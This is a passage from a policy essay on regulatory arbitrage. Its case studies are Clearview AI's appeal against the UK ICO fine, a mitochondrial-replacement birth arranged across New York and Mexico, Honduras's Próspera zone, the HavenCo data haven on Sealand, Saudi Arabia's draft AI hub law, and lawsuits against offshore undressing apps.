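Clearview won its 2023 appeal against the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) because of who its customers were. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and both sides accepted that UK privacy law cannot govern how a foreign government conducts its policing. Clearview's general counsel testified that all its clients carried out law enforcement or national security work, and the ICO did not challenge this. The First-tier Tribunal concluded that Clearview's own handling of data was part of an excluded activity.

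If that ruling had stood, a private company could have escaped the GDPR by choosing its customers. Clearview had sold to commercial clients before 2020 and stopped because of a legal settlement in the United States. The tribunal agreed that nothing would prevent Clearview from selling to them again, but decided the case on the service as it was when the ICO issued the fine. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, said he was appealing to clarify whether businesses profiting from pictures of British people could claim to be engaged in law enforcement. Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI* reports both his statement and Clearview's reply that the appeal had no merit.

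The Upper Tribunal found that the First-tier Tribunal had not explained why Clearview's position followed from that of its clients. It also read the exclusion much more narrowly, as marking the boundary between the EU's powers and those of its member states. On that reading, the exclusion does not concern foreign governments, which international law already protects from regulation by other states.

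Clearview therefore had to explain why that protection should extend to a private supplier. Its barrister, Anya Proops, argued that when a police officer uploads a photograph, the officer's work and Clearview's search become "two sides of the same coin", so regulating the search would indirectly regulate a foreign state. The judges replied that the client and the company perform separate tasks, one after the other, as the parties to any electronic transaction do. They found no authority for giving immunity to a company that supplies a state independently and on commercial terms.

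Clearview also needed to be very close to its clients to share their protection, yet independent of them to avoid responsibility for their monitoring. It stressed its independence in the same hearing and never claimed to be any government's agent. The judges accepted that a private company acting as a state's agent can sometimes share the state's immunity, so a firm that really was a foreign government's agent might have a better case. An AI operation run directly by a foreign state would be better protected still.

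Proops also made a more general objection, based on the British courts' presumption that Parliament does not intend to bind foreigners abroad. Courts presume this partly because trying to bind them is usually futile. The judges accepted the principle but thought it did little to help Clearview, because the GDPR expressly applies abroad. They could therefore decide that the law covered Clearview without considering how the ICO would collect the fine.

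*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) uses the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO, to explain the three questions Clearview put to the court. They are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International says Clearview loses the appeal if the court finds that it monitors behaviour itself. The argument about foreign police matters only if the court finds that the clients do the monitoring and that Clearview's work is related to it.

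### What Clearview has paid and changed

Clearview is fighting its case in Britain. It has not paid the other fines or stopped handling Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. No British tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was the right size. If the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, the case will go back for that decision.

The deletion order may worry Clearview more than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that such an order could end its business. The argument has some merit, because Clearview's technology cannot tell where the person in a picture lives, and the company estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried data on where they were taken. To be sure of removing the British pictures, it might have to delete a great many of other people's.

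Yet Clearview did make changes for Illinois after settling with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022. It blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in the state. It also stopped processing faces from pictures with Illinois location data, from servers with Illinois internet addresses and from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their address. These filters must miss many residents, but the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview had taken no such steps for the UK. It had even stopped offering British residents a way to ask for their pictures to be removed.

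The most likely explanation for the difference is that American courts have more leverage over Clearview. As an American company with American customers, it cannot ignore them, whereas a European regulator would need an American court's help to collect money from it and might not get it. Getting compensation through American lawsuits has not been simple either. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* describes how a federal appeals court threw out a settlement with people whose photographs Clearview had used. The court objected that nobody representing the nationwide group had signalled agreement to a deal with such "meager" benefits.

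A company can leave a fine unpaid and still be within a regulator's reach. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed fines of about €4.5 billion and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026). A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, which can take years. Once the court confirms it, a company with an Irish subsidiary has staff, property and income within reach. By contrast, a final judgment against Clearview would give the ICO a valid debt but nothing in Britain to collect it from.

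The regulators have some power over Clearview's potential customers. The First-tier Tribunal noted that the ICO could act against a British police force that used the service unlawfully. European law can therefore help to prevent police in Europe from using Clearview, but the company's database still includes Europeans' faces. Similarly, a country could ban its residents from buying the services of an obedient AI system run from abroad, and the operator could still use the system against them for customers elsewhere.

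### Going after the managers

In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria. The GDPR allows member states to add their own penalties for breaches, and section 63 of Austria's data protection law makes some breaches crimes. CyberInsider reports that noyb wants a full criminal investigation of the company and personal liability for its managers, who could go to prison if convicted. The Austrian prosecutor has to decide whether to pursue the complaint.

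The Dutch regulator had already said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* gives the conditions for such liability: the managers must know of the violations, have the authority to stop them, and knowingly let them continue. After several published decisions against the company, its managers would find it hard to claim they did not know.

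Clearview can do without a European office indefinitely, but its managers may want to visit Europe, where they could be arrested without American consent. Goldsmith described the same threat to internet publishers. The threat would get pictures removed from the database only if the managers valued being able to visit Europe more than the European part of their business. Max Schrems, who leads noyb, pointed out that European authorities run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bicycles. But a bicycle thief's own country usually regards the theft as a crime too, while Clearview's customers include American police forces, and Austria would need American help to bring Clearview's managers to trial.

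## Biotechnology: banned procedures carried out abroad

Clearview could serve its customers without opening a European office, but a doctor who offers a banned treatment has less freedom because doctor and patient have to be in the same room. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the first birth after spindle transfer, a procedure that American law effectively bans. His team made the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico. But his clinic, his company and his advertising stayed in the United States, where the regulator had authority over them.

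### The first birth after spindle transfer

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits through the mother's egg. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal illnesses such as Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system. In spindle transfer, a form of mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist moves the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed. Sperm then fertilises the rebuilt egg. The child gets its chromosomes from its parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor.

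According to the review *Three-parent babies*, Zhang's patient carried Leigh syndrome without symptoms and had lost two children and suffered four miscarriages. The team rebuilt and fertilised five eggs. Four developed into early embryos, but only one had normal chromosomes. It became a boy with less than 6% of his mitochondrial DNA from his mother.

At first, outsiders did not know where the work had been done. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano had to publish a follow-up to their analysis of the case's legality, *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (2017), after Zhang's team disclosed that most of the work had taken place in New York. The table combines the team's account with the list of steps in the *Response* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green and the objections that the American regulator later raised.

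| Step | Place | American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating the ovaries, collecting eggs | New York | None |
| Spindle transfer and fertilisation | New York | Making an unapproved biological product |
| Testing and freezing the embryo | New York | None |
| Shipping the embryo | New York to Mexico | Exporting it without an exemption |
| Thawing and implanting the embryo | Guadalajara | None |

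Zhang had said that in Mexico "there are no rules", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000*. Gizmodo gives a different explanation for why he split the procedure between the two countries. American law prevented him from implanting a genetically modified embryo, and Mexican rules hindered making one, so he did each half in the country where it seemed easier.

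### A ban made from a budget clause

The effective US ban on spindle transfer has two parts, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in a letter to Zhang. Congress never passed a law that simply prohibits the procedure.

The FDA (2017) treats an embryo made by spindle transfer as a drug and a biological product, because the procedure involves more than "minimal manipulation" of cells. Selling such a product requires a licence, and testing it on people requires an investigational new drug application in effect. Since December 2015, Congress has put a clause in its annual spending acts that forbids the FDA to spend money accepting such applications for embryos "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Researchers therefore cannot legally test these embryos in people, though this ban would weaken if Congress left the clause out of a single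 year's act.

BuzzFeed dates Zhang's procedure to the summer of 2015, before the clause existed. The FDA did not need the clause to object to what he had done, because he had no application in effect in 2015 either, and the embryo he sent to Mexico met none of the export exemptions. One exemption required an application in effect, and others required him to certify the export or give notice of it in writing, which he had not done. An exemption from the duty to notify covered only certain countries, not including Mexico.

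Lawyers and doctors disputed how deliberate this was. Norbert Gleicher and colleagues wrote to the journal that had published the case, arguing that the arrangement showed a clear intent to breach FDA guidelines. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, and a co-author replied that the critics had misunderstood those guidelines. In its letter, the FDA did not discuss intent, but it took the view that Zhang had broken American law before the embryo reached Mexico, so the trip to Guadalajara had not taken him outside that law. That makes the case closer to evasion than to successful arbitrage.

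### What the regulator could reach

In April 2016 Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial. In the request, his company, Darwin Life, promised that until the FDA authorised a trial, it would not use spindle transfer in the United States again to support work abroad. The FDA refused the meeting because of the budget clause.

It nevertheless kept advertising. By the summer of 2017 Zhang was offering spindle transfer to a much larger market, women who had trouble conceiving because of their age, for what Gizmodo reported was up to $100,000. He planned to prepare the eggs in the United States and implant the embryos elsewhere, as before. On 4 August the FDA wrote to him at his Manhattan clinic. It listed claims from his websites, including "a cure for Mitochondrial Disease", and asked him to explain in writing how he would correct the violation and prevent another.

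The letter imposed no fine, but Zhang had good reason to take it seriously. He could lose his Manhattan clinic, whose ordinary business also depended on complying with FDA rules, so he could not treat the FDA as Clearview treats the French or Greek regulator. The clinic was still at the same address in June 2022, when the FDA sent it a warning letter about biologics, *Zhang Medical P.C. dba New Hope Fertility Center* (2022).

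The business could still treat American patients abroad. The public broadcaster KPBS (2018) reported in June that Valery Zukin's clinic in Ukraine and a New York clinic had formed a company, Darwin Life-Nadiya. It marketed mitochondrial replacement for infertility to American women willing to travel to Ukraine. Women from Britain, Brazil and Israel were also undergoing the procedure.

If the Ukrainian clinic did all the laboratory work, this version avoided both acts on which the FDA had based its case against the first birth: making an embryo in New York and exporting it. Only the marketing and the New York partner remained in the United States, and the patient had to travel much further than the frozen embryo had. The FDA had made the trade less convenient for Americans but could not end it.

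### Who finds out whether it works

Britain licenses mitochondrial replacement, and Australia became the second country to approve it, according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three 'Parents'*. Only one British clinic, in Newcastle, had a licence, and the fertility regulator had to approve each use. Newcastle Hospitals reports that all eight babies in its programme were healthy at birth and had either no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA or too little to be likely to cause disease. The United States kept its ban after these births, according to *Three-Parent IVF*, an article in the University of Southern California's Viterbi Conversations in Ethics.

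Families who go abroad for mitochondrial replacement get less protection, and other people learn less from their experience. Clinics in Ukraine, Greece and other countries have offered the procedure without oversight, according to *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group that has long criticised the practice. The Center finds the evidence for using it to treat general infertility unconvincing, and points to reports that traces of the mother's mitochondrial DNA can increase again after the procedure. Doctors would need to follow the children for years to see how much this matters, which is harder when the family and the clinic are in different countries.

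Clinics have more reason to announce births than miscarriages, so news of births abroad doesn't show how often the treatment fails. If a clinic is unsupervised, no regulator requires it to report both numbers. Complications may appear only after the patient has gone home, and a doctor there may not know exactly what the clinic did. The country that banned the treatment may therefore bear some of its consequences without being able to measure them.

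### Próspera and its disputed law

Zhang had to work within Mexico's existing laws, but the founders of Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, obtained the power to write many of their own. Companies there have offered visitors gene therapies that the FDA has not approved. The zone has also hosted Vitalia, which Foreign Policy in Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* describes as a biotech initiative.

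Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, begins in 2011, when the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow "model cities" of the kind the American economist Paul Romer promoted. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it, and in 2013 it created a similar system under a new name, Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). Foreign investors could run these zones with their own regulations, courts and taxes. The first zone, Próspera, opened nearly seven years later with backing from venture funds led by figures such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

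After Xiomara Castro became president in 2022, the Honduran Congress repealed the ZEDE law and began removing the zones from the constitution. The decrees are listed in an arbitration document from the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). On 20 September 2024, the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Centroamérica360's *Corte Suprema de Honduras declara inconstitucionales las Zonas de Empleo* reports that the ruling retroactively annulled both the constitutional amendment and the law. The day before the ruling, the zone Próspera had warned in *Potential Consequences of Declaring the ZEDE Law Unconstitutional with Retroactive Effect* (2024) that such a decision would frighten investors and contradict established Honduran law.

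The court's ruling was retroactive, so the zone never had valid authority to permit the treatments a clinic had already given there. If Honduras had only repealed the law, the clinic could have said that those treatments were legal at the time.

Próspera was still operating normally a month after the judgment, according to CriptoNoticias (2024). El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that it was consolidating its hold on land in Roatán. In July, Próspera announced a biotechnology collaboration with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026) describes the aim as a regional centre for manufacturing, research and "next-generation" therapies.

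The most likely reason for Honduras's restraint is the cost of closing the zone. Próspera's American investors are claiming about $10.7 billion from Honduras under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. They argue that Honduras guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years (Honduras Próspera, *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits*, 2025). The case was still running in May 2026, when the arbitrators invited outsiders to apply to make submissions (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 7*, 2026). Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August, which Mason interprets as a message to foreign investors (*Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

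Investors also have political support. Foreign Policy in Focus quotes María Elvira Salazar, a Republican in the US Congress, warning Honduras after the 2024 ruling to "be careful with expropriating the ZEDEs". So while the FDA restricts unapproved treatments in the United States, a trade agreement and at least one prominent politician help to protect a place where Americans can buy them.

In September 2026 the zones were still "legally void" (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026). That month the Honduran state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing two men linked to Próspera of treason and usurping public functions. One of them had taken an oath as the zone's "civil prosecutor" (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). Próspera responded by proposing talks with the government (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones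 hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The arbitrators planned to inspect the investments in October.

A haven's own government can thus threaten the business more than the government its customers are avoiding, and the same would be true of a special legal zone for computing. But Próspera's survival suggests that once foreigners have built and invested in a zone, the host may find it expensive to enforce even a final judgment of its highest court.

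### Looking for a country that permits embryo editing

In 2025 journalists reported that American start-ups were looking for a country that would let them edit human embryos. Editing changes the embryo's own genes rather than just replacing its mitochondria. The budget clause clearly applies to editing, since it covers any heritable genetic modification of an embryo.

Zhang's experience suggests that such a company should not split the work between countries as he did. An embryo edited in an American laboratory would be subject to the FDA's rules before anyone froze or shipped it. The company would need a country that allowed both the editing and the implantation, with embryologists willing to work there and parents willing to travel there. It would also want that country's law to last for the decades it takes to monitor a child's health, whereas the Honduran zones went from constitutional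 amendment to repeal in nine years.

A company that moved all its laboratory work abroad might still have founders and investors in the United States and recruit parents there, which would give the government some leverage. Congress could make it an offence for Americans to pay for or organise embryo editing anywhere, much as countries already punish some crimes their citizens commit abroad. But if the law came into force after the parents had brought a child home, the state could punish the adults but could not undo the birth, and it could hardly seize the child.

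### Patients have to travel, but an AI's output does not

Every treatment in these cases required someone to be physically present in a particular place. Zhang's team needed a patient, a donor, skilled embryologists and two clinics to produce one birth. A second child would have required more eggs and another pregnancy. These requirements keep the trade small and expensive and involve many people who might talk. The treatments also leave travel bookings, medical notes and eventually a patient or child whom another doctor can examine.

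A customer can have an obedient AI system do forbidden work without leaving home, by sending instructions to a foreign server and receiving a document, a program or a video in return. The same model can serve another customer a moment later. Like model weights, a frozen embryo can cross a border in a small container and be used on the other side. But the embryo can produce at most one pregnancy, whereas whoever controls the weights can copy them as often as they like.

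Zhang also wanted credit for a medical first, so he published the case. The FDA's letter cites his journal article as its source for where he made the embryo and where he sent it. A controller who uses AI to run a fraud has no reason to publish an account of it.

The people at risk also differ. Most adults who go abroad for an unproven treatment have chosen to take the risk, although the children born from it have not. Someone who uses an AI system to deceive or attack others harms people who never agreed to it. The victims' government has a stronger reason to intervene than the FDA has with a willing patient, but it may have much less warning.

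Some AI tasks, however, are still subject to the constraints of medicine. If a controller asks a model abroad to design an unapproved gene therapy, the design can arrive by email, but someone still has to manufacture the therapy and inject it. A state that cannot stop the design can regulate the laboratory and the clinic, as the FDA did with Zhang. There is no later step to regulate when the AI's output does the harm by itself, as with a forged video or a program that breaks into a bank.

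## Data havens: Sealand's HavenCo and Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law

HavenCo sold computer hosting from Sealand, a disused sea fort off England. Its founders wanted a data haven, where customers could keep material that was illegal at home. They easily found permissive law, but HavenCo also needed network connections, customers who could take payments, and a host that would keep its promises. When Sealand took over the business in 2002, HavenCo lacked the kind of outside support that Próspera's investors had when Honduras's highest court ruled against their zone, which included a trade agreement and at least one ally in the US Congress.

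### What HavenCo sold

*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) traces the idea of a data haven to the 1970s, when countries began to regulate databases of personal information within their borders and some companies responded by shipping their computers to places with looser laws. An association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Officials saw havens as a threat to privacy, but twenty years later the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey wanted one to protect free speech from governments. Hastings had already tried the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where pornography and gambling were illegal and a court could shut a company down.

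Sealand looked better. It is a 120-by-50-foot platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality.

HavenCo opened on Sealand in 2000. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money, but would host almost anything else. The founders expected their typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records away from a court, and thought revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

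### Why it failed

HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and its provider then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage without any government cutting Sealand off. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land, partly because every piece of equipment had to arrive by inflatable boat.

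Payments were another difficulty. To collect money from players in a given country, gambling companies that approached HavenCo had to set up a company there, and they usually then rented servers there as well. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

Moving records offshore also did not protect a customer that stayed at home. A court with power over a company can order it to produce any files it controls, wherever they are, and can jail managers who refuse. Grimmelmann argues that most potential customers were therefore better off either obeying the law or ignoring it. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, later used a host in Arkansas because American law protected its speech. Professional criminals could instead rent a server with a stolen credit card.

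HavenCo also misjudged its host. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed streaming films from Sealand using DVDs he had bought legally. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would get Britain to put pressure on Sealand, and Lackey began to withdraw from the company. That November, Sealand agreed to take HavenCo over and deal with its debts. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept computers he had left behind and never paid the $220,000 it owed him. Bates's son Michael disputes this account and says he also put a lot of work into HavenCo for almost nothing. Much of what is known about the collapse comes from a talk Lackey gave in 2003, so it is largely his version.

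Lackey could hardly sue Sealand for breaking the contract. A foreign court that could enforce it could also make Sealand obey other laws, and HavenCo's business was to sell hosting beyond the reach of those laws.

Sealand's claim to independence was weak. When a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges in 1968, the judge found only that Parliament had not applied the Firearms Act so far out to sea, and he thought it had the power to do so. Sealand's supporters nonetheless relied on the decision. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which took in the platform. HavenCo's business plan included accepting British law as a last resort, and in 2001 Sealand's chief of security was counting on Britain to keep foreign powers and terrorists away.

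Grimmelmann thinks HavenCo failed because Sealand had too little law to restrain the family that ruled it. Goldsmith and Wu, in *Who Controls the Internet?*, put more weight on governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. HavenCo's shortage of customers probably did more damage than either, since a profitable company could have paid for better connections and might have kept the family's goodwill. Grimmelmann's point matters more for a successful haven, because its host has more to gain by seizing it.

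### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has proposed hosting foreign data under the law of the country it comes from. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* points out that, despite its title, the draft contains no rules for AI as such. The draft provides for "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where foreign law applies. A hub can be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one.

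The table draws on Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law governs | Whose courts and authorities can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | That government's, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia | Depends on the treaty, which also sets immunities for staff and premises |
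| Extended | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | That of the foreign state that signed the treaty | Depends on the treaty; the foreign state must guarantee that the operator complies |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi-based provider | That of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | That state's courts and authorities have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content, though Saudi Arabia may act against harmful hosting |

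The extended hub is the least settled of the three. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* finds the draft unclear about which privileges this type of hub would carry. Yates writes in *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* that an operator would also remain under Saudi law for anything it did outside the hub.

Suppose a German company runs an AI system in a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia has approved Germany as a source of law, and a German court wants the system's logs. Ordinarily the court could not enforce an order on Saudi territory without Saudi consent. Under the draft, O'Connell explains in *KSA*, foreign courts and authorities could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve the content of a virtual hub. Saudi Arabia would in effect consent in advance. HavenCo, by contrast, had promised its customers that no foreign court could get at their files.

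A company that moved into such a hub to avoid German law would therefore still be subject to it. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that hubs could let the GDPR and the EU AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia without any complex procedure.

The German owners might get round this by setting up a company in a permissive country and renting space through it, because the governing law depends on where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. Saudi Arabia would first have to approve that country, which gives it a chance to keep out obvious havens. The "exclusive jurisdiction" would bind only Saudi Arabia, so any German law that covers citizens abroad would still apply to the owners.

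The draft also lets Saudi authorities act when they reasonably consider that hosting something could harm the kingdom or any other state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Nussbaum's election campaign would fit that description closely. But the power is discretionary, so the neighbouring state could not require Saudi Arabia to use it.

The Saudi Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or after a break in diplomatic relations. The law would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move out, which is more notice than Lackey says he got. That is ample time to copy a model's weights to another country, but not nearly enough to build a large data centre there.

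### Estonia's data embassy

The private hub resembles an existing arrangement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement between the two governments that protects the premises much as if they were an embassy. The copies are meant to keep the Estonian state working if an attack or disaster disables its computers at home. Estonia remains in charge of its data, and the arrangement does not allow anyone to escape Estonian law.

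Saudi Arabia's extended and virtual hubs would go further by offering foreign law to private companies. Private companies are a much larger market, and the host would have to decide how far to trust a business it knows only as a customer, a question Estonia and Luxembourg did not face.

None of the three hubs has a legal basis yet. CMS describes the draft as not enacted, and a 9 June blog post, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), described it as still under review. Saudi Arabia has apparently not published an amended version since. If passed, the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi Cabinet approved rules for a Cloud Computing Zone in December 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Cabinet approves regulatory frameworks for 4 SEZs* (2025), but those rules are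 a separate measure for a special economic zone.

### Could someone build an AI haven now?

A slow internet connection would be less of a problem for an AI haven than it was for HavenCo, at least for text. HavenCo's satellite link, at 128 kilobits a second, could carry more than 2,000 words of plain English every second, enough for hundreds of people to read an AI system's answers as they appeared. The model weights could arrive on a disk. Video would need far more capacity. Other countries could also easily block a haven that has only a few links to the internet, as Grimmelmann notes of Sealand.

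The chips and electricity required depend on the size of the operation. A small open-weight model can run on a few machines with a diesel generator, so a platform like Sealand could host one. But a controller who needs only a few machines can hide them at home or rent them under a false name, and so has little use for a haven, as was true of the criminals HavenCo failed to attract.

A haven is more useful to someone who needs too much computing power to hide. The host must supply thousands of chips, large amounts of electricity and cooling, and engineers willing to live there. Saudi Arabia advertises more than its law to AI companies, as the title of Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) indicates. Such a country has trading partners it would not want to upset, and it needs advanced chips, many of which companies can export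 from the United States only with a licence.

A large data centre is also a fixed target. HavenCo's last resort was to drop its servers into the sea, which would be impractical for a data centre costing billions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The Gulf already faces this kind of risk. In March 2026 the Saudi Cabinet condemned Iranian attacks on the kingdom and other countries, which had hit airports and oil facilities, according to Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 ‘Year of AI’* (2026).

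### Control by the company's home state

A host country may not have final control over what happens in its data centres if an American company runs them. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that Saudi data embassies could let the United States control computing power inside the kingdom, to keep China from using it to acquire advanced military AI. A data embassy could extend a foreign government's control over AI instead of weakening it.

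On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him saying both that the government would not allow such projects and that companies could go ahead if they paid. He also said he would stop a proposed data centre in Finland. He did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start, and he admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres overseas (Inquisitr, *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad*, 2026), so a tax that covered existing centres would be a far bigger step than one on new construction.

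Trump's stated aims were to keep jobs in the United States and stay ahead of China, and he said nothing about people using foreign data centres to avoid the law. As he described it, the tax would apply both to a project in Finland, which applies the EU AI Act, and to one in a country with no AI rules. The tax might even help a haven, because if American companies stayed away, a local or Chinese operator could build the data centre, and the United States would lose a company it could order to cut off a customer.

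The most secure haven would be a country that has its own chips, electricity and armed forces and is willing to defy states that object. China comes closest today. Grimmelmann observes that if HavenCo had found an ally strong enough to protect Sealand from Britain, the servers would presumably have been better off in the ally's own territory. But a government that strong can also read the customer's files, dictate what the AI system is used for or seize the machines, and the customer could no more stop it than Lackey could on Sealand.

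## Undressing apps run from abroad

An undressing app is an AI service that takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. The people who run these services work from ordinary countries without any special legal arrangement, through a small company or no visible company at all, and sell to anyone with an internet connection. Since 2024, authorities in several countries have acted against them, and the services have usually responded by no longer serving those authorities' countries.

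These services are a clear example of obedient AI offered across borders, because the software accepts orders that a human retoucher might refuse. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) alleges that several sites told users to get the consent of the person in the picture, but that none of the sites checked. It also alleges that seven of the eleven owners had at least one site that would process pictures of children.

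### How the operators set up the business

The operators did not have to develop the AI themselves. According to the city, the services are built on open-weight image models, which anyone can train further on pornography. Some developers later added safeguards to new releases, but the older versions still circulate.

The city's lawsuit covers 16 websites, which together had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The table totals the complaint's traffic figures by owner location. The payment methods reflect what the city believed when it filed the case.

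| Where the owner was | Owners | Visits, January to June 2024 | How customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two companies | About 17.5 million | Cards, payment apps, cryptocurrency |
| United Kingdom | One company, Itai Tech | About 57 million | Cryptocurrency, with PayPal on one site |
| Estonia | Two companies, one with a registered address in Serbia, and one individual | About 31 million | Cards, payment apps, cryptocurrency |
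| Unknown | Five owners the city could not identify | About 115 million | Cryptocurrency only, for three of the five |

Just over half the traffic therefore went to owners the city could not name. Every owner it could name accepted at least one ordinary form of payment, while three of the five unknown owners accepted only cryptocurrency. Eleven owners are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because card companies and payment apps usually try to identify the people they pay.

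The city's case depended on who owned the sites and whom they harmed, and hardly at all on where the servers were. A website is also easy to replace. In May 2024 or soon after, one of the unknown owners moved its undressing feature to a new site and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same.

The owner of ClothOff, a service that Italy's data protection authority has named, is even harder to reach. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that a lawsuit in New Jersey names a company in the British Virgin Islands as the owner and two people in Minsk, Belarus, as the operators. If the lawsuit is correct, ClothOff is spread over two jurisdictions, compared with six for Nussbaum's imaginary election firm.

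### San Francisco's lawsuit

Before 2024, users were the people most likely to face a court. In southern Spain, a juvenile court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates (Fortune, 2024), but the tool they had used was still online.

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's elected city attorney, instead sued the owners of undressing sites, wherever they were, under California's unfair competition law. He asked the court to fine them and ban them from running such sites. Apparently no other authority had tried this.

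The first owner to settle was an American company, Briver of New Mexico. It accepted a permanent ban and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By then the city had also identified several of the unknown owners and added them to the case, and ten of the most-visited sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. Some companies that sell and manage domain names had helped take sites down, which they can do without knowing where the owner lives.

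Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that his office had served court papers on eight defendants, two of whom had settled, and was still trying to serve another. He expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond, against Itai Tech and two Estonian companies, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. He said eleven sites had shut down "at least in California", though a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else.

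A default judgment would be difficult to collect in Tallinn or Norwich, where Itai Tech had its registered office. Its main use may be in the United States, where Chiu could show it to any company that provides a site's domain name or processes its payments. That company would then find it harder to say it was waiting for a court to decide.

### Meta's lawsuit over advertising

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK in Hong Kong for advertising undressing apps on its platforms. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the complaint, the company had placed more than 87,000 advertisements that broke Meta's rules. Indicator reports that Meta repeatedly removed the advertisements and the company repeatedly found ways to place more.

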